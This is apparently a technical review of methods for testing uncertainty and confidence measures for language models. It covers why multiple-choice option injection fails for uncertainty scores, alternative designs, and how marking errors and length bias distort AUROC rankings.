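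ln(n + 1) − [S + (k + 1) ln(k + 1) − k ln k] / (n + 1),

where S is the sum of m ln m over the original groups, m is the size of a group, and 0 ln 0 counts as 0. Only k differs between the options of one question. The entropy falls as k rises, while the degree-based confidence, (k + 1)/(n + 1), rises with k. Counting distinct meanings gives a coarser version of the same ranking. The count stays at three for Saturn, Jupiter and Uranus and rises to four for Neptune, so it only separates options that the model gave from those it did not.

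This test can't show whether 0.898 was the right level of uncertainty. A second model might answer Saturn ten times out of ten, and a third might answer Saturn four times and name six other planets once each. The entropies for the example model and these two are 0.898, 0 and 1.748. Adding Saturn gives the lowest recomputed entropy for each model, so all three get an AUROC of 1. They would still get an AUROC of 1 if a programming error added 5 to every entropy for this question.

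Pooling the recomputed entropies of several questions creates another problem. Suppose the model answers a second four-option question correctly ten times out of ten. Adding the correct option leaves the entropy at 0, while adding any of the three wrong ones raises it to 0.305. The AUROC is 1 for each question alone but only 0.75 for the two together, because the 0.860 for Saturn is higher than the 0.305 for the second question's wrong options. The second question should have lower uncertainty, since the model answers it more reliably, but the test counts this correct difference as an error.

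A larger sample makes this worse. With 1,000 answers in the same proportions, adding one option leaves the entropy between 0.898 and 0.905. Comparisons between questions then depend almost entirely on the original entropies and cancel as in the proof. As the number of questions grows, the pooled AUROC approaches 0.5 unless many questions have nearly the same entropy. Using the change in entropy avoids this problem because it subtracts the original U, but that leaves only the confidence measure.

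### Computing uncertainty from the options alone

Another possible repair is to treat the K options, instead of samples, as the set of answers. The agreement-based uncertainty measures of Lin and colleagues require only the similarities between pairs of answers, so a tester can compute them from the options. If the options are four different planets, each has a similarity of 0 to the others, which gives an entropy of ln 4, or 1.386, a degree-based uncertainty of 0.75, and four distinct meanings. The tester could obtain these values without running a model, so they are the same for every model. Since exam writers normally give the options different meanings, the entropy would be ln K for almost every question.

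With graded similarities, the result varies between questions because the options are worded differently. Suppose a medical question has the options "increases the heart rate", "decreases the heart rate", "increases the blood pressure" and "decreases the blood pressure". Under Jaccard similarity, which counts shared words, the degree-based uncertainty is 0.48. The planet question scores 0.75, so it would seem more uncertain even for a model that answers every question about planets correctly and can only guess about medicine.

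Averaging the confidences of the injected options does not give a U, although averaging C over sampled answers does. In the planet example, the average over the options is (7 + 4 + 2 + 1)/44 = 0.318. For a model that answers Jupiter ten times out of ten, it is (1 + 11 + 1 + 1)/44, which is also 0.318. In both cases each of the ten samples matches one of the options, and the average is then the same however the samples are divided among them. An average over samples reflects their spread because it counts each answer as often as the model gives it, whereas an average over the options counts each option once.

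Weighting the options by the model's probabilities would make the result depend on the model again. But the result would describe a distribution over the listed options, which can differ greatly from the distribution over the answers the model could generate.

### What to compare an uncertainty measure with

Even if the tester computed U correctly, the answer key would contain no value to compare it with. The key labels individual answers, and all it records about any question as a whole is that one of the K options is correct. In their survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) explain that uncertainty in the sense of spread has no ground truth. Testers therefore have to compare it with a target that does, and most choose correctness. The survey also mentions two other interpretations of a model's certainty, as a reflection of what the model knows or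 as faithfulness to a text it was given.

For questions without an accompanying text, a tester could choose among at least three targets: expected accuracy, the true spread of the valid answers (whatever the model knows), and the model's ignorance, which corresponds to epistemic uncertainty. The following four cases give different results for each target:

| Question and model's answers | Entropy of the answers | Expected accuracy | True spread (entropy) | Model lacks knowledge? |
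|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planet with most moons: Saturn 6, Jupiter 3, Uranus 1 | 0.898 | 0.6 | 0 | Yes |
| Same question: Jupiter 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Last Eagles Super Bowl win, asked in 2023: half 2017, half 2018 | 0.693 | 1 | 0.693 | No |
| Next roll of a fair die: all six numbers equally often | 1.792 | 0.167 | 1.792 | No |

The true spread of the Super Bowl question assumes that both years deserve equal weight. If entropy should be higher where expected accuracy is lower, it orders three of the six pairs of cases correctly. It correctly orders four of the five pairs that differ in true spread, but only one of the four that differ in ignorance. The cases are hand-picked, but they show that the same four entropies can look useless, good or worse than chance depending on the target.

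The right choice depends on how the score will be used. Expected accuracy suits a system that withholds unreliable answers, since it doesn't matter why an answer is likely to be wrong. A system that asks the user to clarify ambiguous questions needs a score that detects when a question has several valid answers. A system that looks up documents when the model lacks knowledge needs a score that detects missing knowledge specifically, because a search would not help predict the die roll.

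The answer key supplies none of these targets. To estimate expected accuracy, the tester has to generate answers and mark them. In the formula in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, the risk indicator takes the model's own output as an input, so the same question can have a different label for each model. The true spread does not depend on the model, but a key with one correct option per question always sets it to zero. To measure ignorance, the tester has to compare the model's answers with those a fully informed model would give.

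Option injection skips the step in which the model generates its own answers. A confidence measure can still score the injected options, although the test then covers different answers. An uncertainty measure describes the distribution that the model's own answers come from, so without those answers, or some other estimate of that distribution, the test has nothing to evaluate.

Some labels apply to a whole question, so nobody has to mark an answer. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* proposes checking whether U tends to be higher for inputs that come from an unfamiliar source or have been deliberately perturbed. These tests avoid the problem of the constant label, but they measure how U responds to unusual inputs, and they do not use a multiple-choice key.

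### Later work

Apparently, no paper published by late 2026 claims to extend option injection directly to uncertainty measures. Several studies combine multiple-choice questions with uncertainty estimation, but they either keep the generation step or score individual answers.

*Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs* (2026) is closest to MCQA-Eval in procedure. It also turns multiple-choice questions into free-form ones by removing the options, but excludes the SAKURA benchmark because many of its questions make no sense without the options. It then samples the model's own answers, groups them by meaning and measures how they spread over the groups. This is a valid way to compute U because the spread comes from the model. But to compare U with accuracy, a tester again has to mark free-form answers.

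*Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) also keeps the sampling. It has a model answer each question repeatedly and computes an entropy from how often the model gives each answer. Across six models and four question sets, this entropy generally had a higher AUROC than a score based on the model's output probabilities. Here U can differ between questions for reasons related to the model, so the proof above does not apply. However, the entropy describes choices among printed options, and a model may be much more uncertain when it has to produce the answer itself.

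*Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026) groups the model's free-form answers by meaning, turns the groups into the options of a multiple-choice question, adds "None of the above", and asks the model to choose. The probability the model gives each option is the score for the corresponding answer. Although the method starts from the spread of answers, it is a confidence measure because each score applies to one particular answer.

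*CritiCal* (2025) prompts models separately for their uncertainty about a question and their confidence in their answer. On multiple-choice questions, confidence did better on both calibration error and AUROC, while on open-ended ones, uncertainty had the lower calibration error. The comparison treats the two as different quantities, but the uncertainty is a number the model generates about the question. Injecting options would give a tester no new information about it.

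A common convention could lead someone to apply option injection to a U by accident. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) defines U(x) and C(x, y) separately, then reverses the uncertainty scores and evaluates everything as confidence. This works when each question has one generated answer. With injected options, the reversed U would be the same for every option of a question, and a results table would list its AUROC of 0.5 beside those of genuine confidence measures. A reader who finds such a value should check whether the score took the option as an input before concluding that the method failed. If the value is clearly above or below 0.5, the reader should first check the number of options per question.

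## Adaptations that keep the multiple-choice answer key

Option injection leaves every uncertainty measure at chance because all the options of a question share one U. The answer key becomes useful again if each question counts only once and its label records how well the model did on it. Three designs work this way:

| Design | Does the model see the options? | Source of U | Label for each question |
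|---|---|---|---|
| Option probabilities | No, or only with letters | Entropy of the probabilities over the options | Whether the most probable option is wrong |
| Free answers | No | Spread of the sampled answers | Share of answers that match the correct option |
| Repeated choices | Yes | Spread of the chosen letters over several runs | Whether the most frequent choice is wrong |

### Entropy over the option probabilities

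This design starts like option injection and needs no sampling:

1. Write the question as a free-form prompt without its options, and compute the sequence likelihood of each option.
2. Divide each likelihood by the sum of them all, so that the results add up to 1.
3. Use the entropy of these normalised probabilities as U.
4. Label the question an error if the most probable option is wrong.
5. Compute the AUROC over all questions, which is now the chance that a question the model gets wrong has a higher entropy than one it gets right.

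Suppose a question's four options have likelihoods of 0.030, 0.010, 0.004 and 0.001. They add up to 0.045, so the normalised probabilities are 0.667, 0.222, 0.089 and 0.022, and the entropy is 0.904 nats. Four equally likely options would have an entropy of ln 4, or 1.386 nats.

The other 95.5% of the model's probability lies outside the listed wordings, and normalising discards it. If it all belonged to rewordings of the top option, the model would almost always give that answer, and the entropy over meanings would be 0.09. If it were split equally among ten unlisted answers, the entropy would be 2.42. The test gives 0.904 in both cases. The label can also be wrong. If other wordings of the second option had a total probability of 0.6, the model would usually give that answer, but the test would still record the first option as the model's choice.

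Holtzman and colleagues called this problem "surface form competition" in 2021. Different wordings of one answer compete for the same probability, so a correct option can lose because the model assigns more probability to a synonym. To correct for this, they divide an option's probability given the question by its probability after a short neutral prompt. This helps options whose wording is generally rare, but it does not recover the probability of wordings missing from the options.

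Option length affects both U and which option ranks first. In the earlier example, "sand" has a probability of 0.05 and "local weather conditions" 0.042. With only these two options, the entropy is 0.689, almost the maximum of 0.693. With the length-corrected values of 0.05 and 0.35, the entropy falls to 0.378. A tester therefore has to fix the length correction before seeing any results.

U also depends on the wrong options that the question writers choose. If they replaced the second option in the four-option example with an absurd one of probability 0.0001, the entropy would drop from 0.904 to 0.500 even though the model had not changed. Tempting wrong options raise the entropy and probably the error rate too, so part of a good AUROC may come from the skill of the question writers.

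### Letters instead of wordings

A common variant shows the model the options and reads the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. Each answer is then a single token, which removes the problems of wording and length. However, U now describes a choice between visible options.

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*, examined whether to normalise these probabilities. They found that the total probability on the letters depended mostly on the prompt, though they had expected that a low total might express general uncertainty. With the prompt they chose, the total was 99% in instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow instructions) and 24% in base models, which have not had this training. With a plainer prompt, the totals were 36% and 59%. The questions were the same, so the missing probability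 mainly reflected how well a model followed the format, which is why normalising improved calibration. This result does not extend to written-out options, where some of the missing probability belongs to real answers.

They also found that most instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter, which makes their confidence values much too high. This does less harm to a test based on AUROC, because the tester can still rank two questions with entropies of 0.001 and 0.002, provided they read the probabilities directly instead of estimating them from a few samples.

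Models may favour an answer letter regardless of which option it labels. In *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs*, Grace and Wang put the correct answer in each position in turn. On one question set, the model Audio Flamingo 3 was right 54.5% of the time when the correct answer was at A to D, but only 19.7% of the time when it was at E.

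To remove such effects from U, the tester has to average each option's probability over the different orders before computing the entropy. Suppose a model gives 0.97 to whichever option is at A and 0.01 to each of the other three. The entropy is then 0.168 for every order, so averaging the entropies also gives 0.168. But if each option takes each position once, its average probability is 0.25, which gives an entropy of 1.386. The second value is better because the model has no preference between the answers themselves.

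Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues (2025), in *When an LLM is apprehensive about its answers*, tested a close relative of this design on about 12,000 MMLU-Pro questions, most of which have ten options. Their U is the entropy at the answer token over the model's whole vocabulary, so it includes the probability of tokens that aren't option labels. These are some of the AUROC values for predicting errors:

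| Subject | Phi-4 | Mistral 24B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Mathematics | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Physics | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Law | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| All questions | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

They conclude that entropy predicts errors in subjects that depend on knowledge, and that this link disappears where reasoning is needed. They cite values of 0.73 for biology and 0.55 for mathematics, but both are for Phi-4. Qwen 72B reaches 0.73 in mathematics, and Phi-4's lowest value is in law. When they divided the questions by whether a separate model classified them as requiring complex reasoning, the difference was small, at 0.59 against 0.56 for Phi-4 and 0.79 against 0.76 for Qwen 72B. The evidence supports a modest weakening of the link where reasoning is needed, at least for models that answer immediately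 in one or two tokens.

Another possible cause of Mistral's poor result is that it was a base model. Müller and colleagues found that base models often put most of their probability outside the option labels. Entropy over the whole vocabulary would then partly measure uncertainty about the answer format. Repeating the analysis with normalised label probabilities would show whether this is the reason.

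The study cannot show whether a ranking of measures carries over to free answers. It has no free-answer condition, and the only other score it tests is a larger model's difficulty rating, which had an AUROC of 0.49.

### Free answers matched to the options

A tester who wants U to describe free generation has to let the model generate. The answer key can still help with the marking:

1. Ask the question without its options and sample, say, ten answers.
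2. Compute U from these answers, for example as semantic entropy.
3. Give a language model the question, the options and one sampled answer, and have it choose the matching option or "none of these". Repeat this for every answer.
4. Take the share of answers matched to the correct option as the expected accuracy.
5. Check whether questions with a higher U have a lower expected accuracy, for instance with AUARC.

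Step 3 brings back a correctness function, but its task is easier because it chooses from a short list instead of rating how close an answer comes to a reference. The tester therefore has no threshold to set. The wrong options also help to define the right one. For example, "the local weather" clearly belongs with "local weather conditions" and not with "sand". The tester still needs a rule for vague answers such as "a gas giant", which matches more than one option of the planet question.

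An answer labeled "none of these" may still be correct, since a question may have valid answers that are missing from its options. Suppose that five of ten answers match the correct option, two match wrong options and three match none. The expected accuracy is 0.5 if the unmatched answers count as wrong, but 0.8 if all three are valid. Reporting the share of unmatched answers lets readers judge how much the result depends on counting them as wrong.

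Also computing U from the matched categories would merge all the unlisted answers into one. If a model answers Saturn four times and names Jupiter, Uranus, Neptune, Mars, Earth and Venus once each, the entropy is 1.748. With the usual four options, the last three answers fall under "none of these", and the entropy falls to 1.419.

None of the studies discussed here tests this full design, but two tested parts of it. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to match badly formatted medical answers to one of four options. It agreed with human annotators on 92 of 100 answers. Free-form answers would probably be harder to match, because the models that wrote these answers had seen the options, and the matching model could not choose "none of these".

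Grace and Wang used a simpler form of matching, with a small model to check whether a free answer conveyed at least as much as the correct option. They first had to remove questions that made no sense without their options. They removed 23 of 995 questions from one set, 78 of 1,000 from another, and 1,181 of 5,000 from a third. In the third set they dropped 11 of the 47 types of task, so a test on the remaining questions doesn't cover those types.

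Hiding the options made most questions much harder. Mean accuracy fell from 69.6% to 29.3% on MMAU and from 57.1% to 29.5% on MMSU. On AQUA-Bench, a benchmark that includes questions where the right response is to abstain, mean accuracy rose from 49.9% to 59.4%. Grace and Wang suggest that abstaining is easier in free text. But they also added a hint about abstaining to some prompts and used only part of the benchmark, so the format may not explain the whole rise.

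### Repeated choices between visible options

In the remaining design, the tester shows the model the options, lets it reason at length, and repeats this several times, reordering the options each time. The tester then converts each chosen letter back to its option, computes the entropy of the choices, and labels the question by whether the most frequent choice is wrong. This requires only the model's text. Letters are easy to extract, so marking is almost free of error as long as the answer key is right.

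Changing the order of the options matters here too. A model that always picks A would have an entropy of 0 over ten runs with a fixed order. If the order changed between runs, its choices might be split 3, 3, 2 and 2 among the four options, for an entropy of 1.37.

Testoni and Calixto applied this method to 1,810 medical questions and ten open models, with ten runs per question. The prompt always included the options, so the study does not compare multiple-choice with open-ended answering, although they describe the answers as open-ended and the models did write explanations. The prompt also told the models to begin with the letter, so those without a separate reasoning phase chose an option before explaining it.

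Entropy over the chosen options did best overall. For the two reasoning models, the AUROC values were:

| Score | DeepSeek-R1-70B | s1.1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy over chosen options | 0.837 | 0.861 |
| Trained score from features of the reasoning text | 0.793 | 0.769 |
| Likelihood of the whole answer | 0.686 | 0.773 |
| Average log-probability per token | 0.661 | 0.735 |

Grace and Wang found the opposite order with visible options. In their multiple-choice test, entropy at the first token averaged 0.735 and entropy over ten sampled choices averaged 0.708. Their models gave the letter first, and the first-token score used only the probabilities for that letter. Testoni and Calixto computed the token-based scores over the full answer, so the wording of the explanation affected the scores even though it didn't determine the choice. The two studies also used different models and subjects,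 but the comparison suggests that rankings can change with the set-up even when the options are visible.

An inaccurate model can have a high AUROC in this design. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the least accurate models Testoni and Calixto tested, had the best overall AUROC because its choices varied most on the questions it got wrong. Measured accuracy also depends on the answer key. All ten models scored between 27% and 35% on speech-language pathology, where guessing gives 25%, although several exceeded 90% on clinical psychology. Errors in the key are one possible explanation, and they would distort the correctness labels used to test every uncertainty measure.

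Very accurate models pose the reverse problem. In an earlier version of the study, *Mind the Gap* (2025), three OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1, had good accuracy and calibration but were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, sometimes worse than smaller open models. Ties may be part of the reason. For example, a model might answer 90 of 100 questions correctly and give the same answer in all ten runs on 80 of those 90 and on six of the ten it gets wrong. If the entropies of the other questions are in random order, the AUROC is only 0.64. More runs would break some of these ties, but not those on questions where the model never changes its answer.

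The number of runs can also change which uncertainty measure scores higher. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), the average score for agreement between runs on health questions was 63.4 with two runs, 69.5 with five and 71.8 with eight. The model's stated confidence from a single run scored 69.9, which is higher than agreement with two or five runs but lower than agreement with eight.

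Some papers convert the entropy into a confidence value, and this creates a further difficulty. *Calibrated?* (2026) divides the entropy of ten choices by ln 4 and subtracts the result from 1. A model that divides its choices evenly among four options then gets a confidence of 0, although a random guess would be right a quarter of the time. If seven choices fall on one option and three on another, the confidence is 0.56, although the leading option's share is 0.7. The conversion doesn't change AUROC, because it only reverses the order, but a calibration score will partly reflect the formula.

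Showing the options also removes much of the difference between uncertainty measures. Two letters either match or differ, so it doesn't matter how well a measure recognises paraphrases, and every agreement-based measure becomes a summary of the same few counts. These summaries can still differ. Ten sampled answers split 6, 2, 1 and 1 have the same entropy as ten split 4, 3 and 3 (1.089), but the degree-based uncertainty is 0.58 for the first split and 0.66 for the second. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* covers 16 sampling-based methods and lists only one of them, semantic entropy, as suitable for both open and closed questions.

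The options can also give away part of the answer. When Grace and Wang deleted the question but kept the recording and the options, accuracy fell only from 57.7% to 54.2%. If the options are "a dog barking" and "a car horn", a model can pick the one that matches the recording without seeing the question. Low uncertainty in such a case is weak evidence of how the model would respond to the question without the options.

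### Benchmarks that judge options one at a time

Two large benchmarks that use multiple-choice questions have "uncertainty" in their titles but mostly test confidence measures. In their main experiment, Müller and colleagues collected 685,000 long answers from 12 models. For multiple-choice questions, they showed the model one option at a time and had it reason ten times about whether that option was correct. The share of runs that reached the same verdict was far better calibrated than P(True) or the confidence that models stated in words.

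That share describes one option, so it is a C. It is hard to convert into a U because the verdicts on different options are independent. The shares can therefore add up to more than 1, for example if a model accepts one option in nine runs out of ten and another in six.

The benchmark gives limited evidence on free generation. It includes arithmetic problems for which the model has to produce a number without being given options, and agreement between runs was again the most reliable score. But these problems differ from the multiple-choice questions in both subject and format, so the comparison mixes the effects of the two. Müller and colleagues decided against rewording the multiple-choice questions as open ones because many depend on their options. They also assessed calibration, and a well-calibrated score is not necessarily the best at ranking.

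In *UBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show a model one proposed answer, which is sometimes wrong, and ask how likely it is to be correct. The multiple-choice options are ten confidence ranges, from 0–10% to 90–100%. The 11,978 items therefore test confidence in a given answer, much as option injection does, and involve no spread of answers.

Wang and colleagues compared their prompt with up to four other methods on samples of 100 items and found that it had lower calibration error in most settings. The error varied with the number of ranges. For one model on one question set, the average of their four calibration errors was 21.0 with five ranges, 18.0 with ten and 25.6 with twenty. These results do not show how uncertainty measures would rank on freely generated answers.

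### Whether rankings carry over to free generation

The most direct evidence comes from Grace and Wang, because they tested four models on largely the same questions with and without options. Averaging their published AUROC values over the 16 combinations of model and question set that appear in both formats gives:

| Uncertainty measure | Options shown | Free answers |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy at the first token | 0.738 | 0.679 |
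| The same, adjusted for the effect of removing the audio | 0.734 | 0.669 |
| Entropy over ten sampled answers | 0.714 | 0.697 |

Sampled entropy moves from last place to first when the options are removed. First-token entropy beats it in 14 of the 16 combinations with options, but in only four without them, with one tie. This is probably because the first token of a multiple-choice answer is the chosen letter, while a free answer may begin with a word such as "the". Using the highest entropy at any token in the free answer raises the average to 0.694, close to that of sampled entropy. Large differences between measures were more likely to hold in both formats. For example, asking the models to check their own answers was clearly weaker than these three measures in both.

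*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* reports a similar result for text. Across 24 methods and four models, those that explicitly use the known options had a clearer advantage on closed questions. On open questions, several other kinds of method did well, including some that combine different signals. A test with visible options can therefore favour measures that depend on information a deployed system will not have.

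*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that a score that adds disagreement with other models usually beat one based on a single model's own answers, both on open questions and on tasks from a multiple-choice benchmark. But on the benchmark tasks, the models justified their answers in free text instead of selecting an option, so this test followed the free-answer design.

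A tester who plans to use the closed formats, which take less work, can check them on a few hundred questions that make sense without their options. The tester runs the closed and free-answer formats on the same questions and counts how many pairs of measures keep their order. Repeating the count on random resamples of the questions shows which reversals could be due to chance. If the order changes reliably, the tester needs the free-answer ranking for a system that answers in free text.

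## Scoring uncertainty by whether generated answers are correct

The usual way to test an uncertainty measure U is to grade answers the model generates freely, without multiple-choice options. U then describes the same answers that are graded, but the result is only as reliable as the grading.

### The procedure

1. Choose questions with short reference answers and ask them in free form.
2. Sample m answers to each question, using the sampling settings of the system in which the measure will run.
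3. Compute U from the samples.
4. Mark the answers with a correctness function.
5. Compute the AUROC or AUARC over all questions.

Lin and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question from each of four models (OPT, LLaMA, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5), using 7,983 questions from CoQA, 9,960 from TriviaQA and 3,610 from Natural Questions. GPT-3.5 rated how well each answer matched the reference answer, from 0 to 100, and answers rated above 70 counted as correct. The researchers checked 99 ratings from each dataset by hand and agreed with 98.0% of them on TriviaQA, 95.9% on Natural Questions and 90.9% on CoQA.

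Sampling more answers per question improves the uncertainty estimates, but with diminishing returns. For LLaMA on TriviaQA, the degree-based uncertainty had an AUARC of 79.9% with three samples, 82.5% with five, 84.3% with ten and 85.3% with twenty. A random order had an AUARC of 61.2%. With OPT and LLaMA, generating 20 answers took between 2 and 11 seconds per question, and comparing them took at most about 0.8 seconds.

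In step 5, the tester must decide what U should predict. If the target is expected accuracy, the planet question's label is 0.6. Many tests instead grade one answer per question, such as the most probable one, and the label would then be 1 if that answer is Saturn. Grading only the most probable answer suits a system that always shows users that answer, while expected accuracy suits a system that samples its answers. Expected accuracy also captures the model's unreliability on questions where its most probable answer is right.

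Expected accuracy has to be estimated from samples. If the true value is 0.6, an estimate from 20 samples has a standard error of about 0.11. Using the same samples to compute both U and the label can also make U look slightly better than it is, because a lucky draw with eight Saturns instead of six would lower the entropy and raise the measured accuracy together. Marking a separate set of samples for the label avoids this bias.

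### Expected accuracy and individual accuracy

Lin and colleagues used two settings. In one, they ordered the questions by U and measured expected accuracy. In the other, they ordered answers by C and measured the accuracy of those individual answers. The highest AUARC that a measure can reach differs between the two. These are their results on Natural Questions, in per cent, with the degree-based measures that use entailment:

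| Model | Random order | Best possible U | Best possible C | Degree-based U | Degree-based C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 8.60 | 23.28 | 29.65 | 18.43 | 21.30 |
| LLaMA | 23.63 | 47.67 | 57.69 | 41.07 | 46.54 |
| Llama 2 | 44.13 | 77.62 | 80.22 | 63.41 | 63.55 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.72 | 90.65 | 91.97 | 74.35 | 74.67 |

For LLaMA, even a perfect uncertainty measure would reach only 47.67%, while a perfect confidence measure would reach 57.69%. This is because U can only be used to keep or reject all the answers to a question together, so it can't separate the six "Saturn" answers from the other four.

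The ceiling for C depends only on overall accuracy. If a share a of the answers is correct, a perfect ordering of many answers has an AUARC of a(1 − ln a), which is 0.577 for a = 0.2363. The ceiling for U also depends on how the correct answers are distributed over the questions. The two ceilings would be equal if the model's answers to each question were either all right or all wrong. No U could improve on a random ordering if every question had the same expected accuracy. The gap therefore reflects how often the model gives both right and wrong answers to the same question, and a tester can compute it from the marked answers before trying any measure.

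Across the three question sets, switching from the degree-based U to the degree-based C raised the AUARC by 2.9 to 5.5 percentage points for OPT and LLaMA, but changed it by only −0.6 to +0.3 points for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. For the latter two models, the ceilings in the two settings were never more than 2.6 points apart, so C had little room to improve on U. The comparison between settings is fair because a score that ignores the particular answer has the same AUARC in both. For example, a score based on the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix had an AUARC of 40.42% for LLaMA on Natural Questions in both settings.

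In Lin and colleagues' tests on CoQA, the degree-based uncertainty measure U predicted the correctness of GPT-3.5's individual answers better than the degree-based confidence measure C, with an AUROC of 0.715 against 0.694. This result qualifies their conclusion that confidence is the more reliable guide to single answers. U can replace C when a model's answers to a question are mostly all right or all wrong.

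### Random marking errors

Random marking errors pull every measure's AUROC towards 0.5, and in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues derive by how much. If the marker reverses each label with the same probability p, whatever the answer, then

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p.

With p = 0.1, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74.

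The derivation assumes that correct and incorrect answers are equally common. When they are not, the loss can be much greater. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are correct, and the marker again reverses one label in ten. It rejects 90 correct answers and accepts 10 incorrect ones. Half of the 180 answers it labels incorrect are then really correct, and the AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.65. Accuracy this high is common on easier question sets. Four of the five models that Ielanskyi and colleagues ran on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set, answered more than 90% of its answerable questions correctly.

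Noisy labels can therefore make a measure look worse on an easy question set than on a hard one, even if it works equally well on both. Within one question set, the better measure still scores higher on average. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, call AUROC under random errors "noisy but unbiased", while Ielanskyi and colleagues call it biased. These claims are compatible because random errors bias the AUROC value towards 0.5 without biasing the comparison between measures.

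### Marking errors that favour some measures

Marking errors that depend on a property of the answer, such as its length, can reverse the ranking of two uncertainty measures. Suppose a model gives 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, and the marker wrongly rejects the 20 longest correct ones. Measure A is unaffected by length and has a true AUROC of 0.80. Measure B assigns those 20 answers lower confidence than all the others and has a true AUROC of 0.75. With the faulty labels, A falls to 0.75 because it scores the rejected answers no differently from the other correct ones. B rises to 0.95 because the answers it ranked lowest now count as incorrect.

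Santilli and colleagues show that answer length has this effect in real tests. They applied seven correctness functions to the answers of four models on four question sets and compared eight scores. Several of the functions were versions of ROUGE, which measures word overlap between an answer and the reference. Longer answers tended to get lower ROUGE-1 marks (a rank correlation of −0.7) and to have lower sequence likelihood (−0.9). As a result, sequence likelihood had a correlation of 0.7 with correctness as measured by ROUGE-1, but only 0.1 with correctness as measured by a language-model judge, whose marks did not depend on length.

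Trained scores can learn the same bias. A probe trained on ROUGE labels had a correlation of −0.7 with answer length, compared with 0.0 for one trained on a judge's labels. A tester who marks answers with ROUGE would therefore credit the first probe for detecting long answers.

To check which scoring methods were reliable, Santilli and colleagues had four people label each of 450 answers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Kappa was 0.83 to 0.86 between the human labellers and 0.80 to 0.85 between the judge and the humans. For ROUGE-L, kappa with the humans was about 0.46 when answers needed a score of 0.1 to count as correct, about 0.2 with a threshold of 0.3, and 0 with a threshold of 0.5, which several earlier papers had used. A badly chosen threshold gives nearly every answer the same label.

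Some errors come from the software. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that widely used versions of ROUGE-2 return zero whenever the answer or the reference has fewer than two words, and that widely used versions of BLEU, another word-overlap score, do so whenever either has fewer than four. Most reference answers in their question sets had only one or two words, so even a perfect answer could get a zero.

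Language-model judges can also share a bias with the scores they help to test, especially if the same model generates and grades the answers. Lin and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-3.5 was asked when standing for the national anthem became law. The reference answer was a date in 1942. GPT-3.5 answered that no federal law required it, then rated its own answer 100. If a measure such as P(True) shares this bias, it will assign the answer high confidence, and the test will count that as a success.

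A simple control is to test answer length as if it were an uncertainty measure. In Santilli and colleagues' test, the length scores competed well when answers were marked by word overlap or text similarity, but ranked last when judges marked them. Using labels from several judges, Ielanskyi and colleagues found answer length among the three best scores in 31% of their settings. They suggest that a model may write more when it doesn't know the answer, so a strong result for length is not always an artefact of the marking. The control is most useful when testers compare its results across correctness functions, because a large change points to a bias in the marking.

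### Choosing a marker to suit a measure

Ielanskyi and colleagues also examined how much a researcher could gain by choosing the correctness function after seeing the results. For each measure, they picked the function and settings that favoured it most. They then counted how often it came among the top three on their question-answering sets and compared this with the result from averaging several judges:

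| Score | Top-three share, averaged judges | Top-three share, most favourable function |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest log-probability of any token | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Perplexity | 0.125 | 0.444 |
| Likelihood of the greedily chosen answer | 0.375 | 0.688 |
| Length of the answer | 0.312 | 0.562 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| P(True) | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| TokenSAR | 0.062 | 0.062 |

The largest gain took a measure from the top three in an eighth of settings to the top three in half of them. These figures show how far the choice of correctness function can be used to manipulate the ranking, but not how biased each function is, because picking the best of many noisy results raises a measure's share even if no function is biased towards it. Most of the shares are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that there were few settings and that one or two changed results would noticeably change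 a share. A tester can avoid selective reporting by fixing the correctness function in advance, or by reporting the ranking under every function tried.

### Averaging several judges

A language-model judge's labels can change with the prompt, the model, and the run. Ielanskyi and colleagues had judges label each answer 14 times, varying all three, and computed a separate AUROC from each set of labels. The standard deviation of the AUROC for a single judge reached 0.04, so a 95% interval would extend about 0.08 either way, which is as large as many published differences between uncertainty measures. The difference between two measures should vary less when both are scored against the same labels.

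They recommend averaging the AUROC over several judges and report that using four halves the standard deviation, with little benefit beyond about ten. They computed this by averaging random draws from the 14 AUROC values. The average of four independent draws always has half the standard deviation of one, so the result doesn't show whether the judges make independent errors. If all of them reject long answers, the average will be stable but wrong. Using several judges is inexpensive in any case, since all the judging in the study cost about $40.

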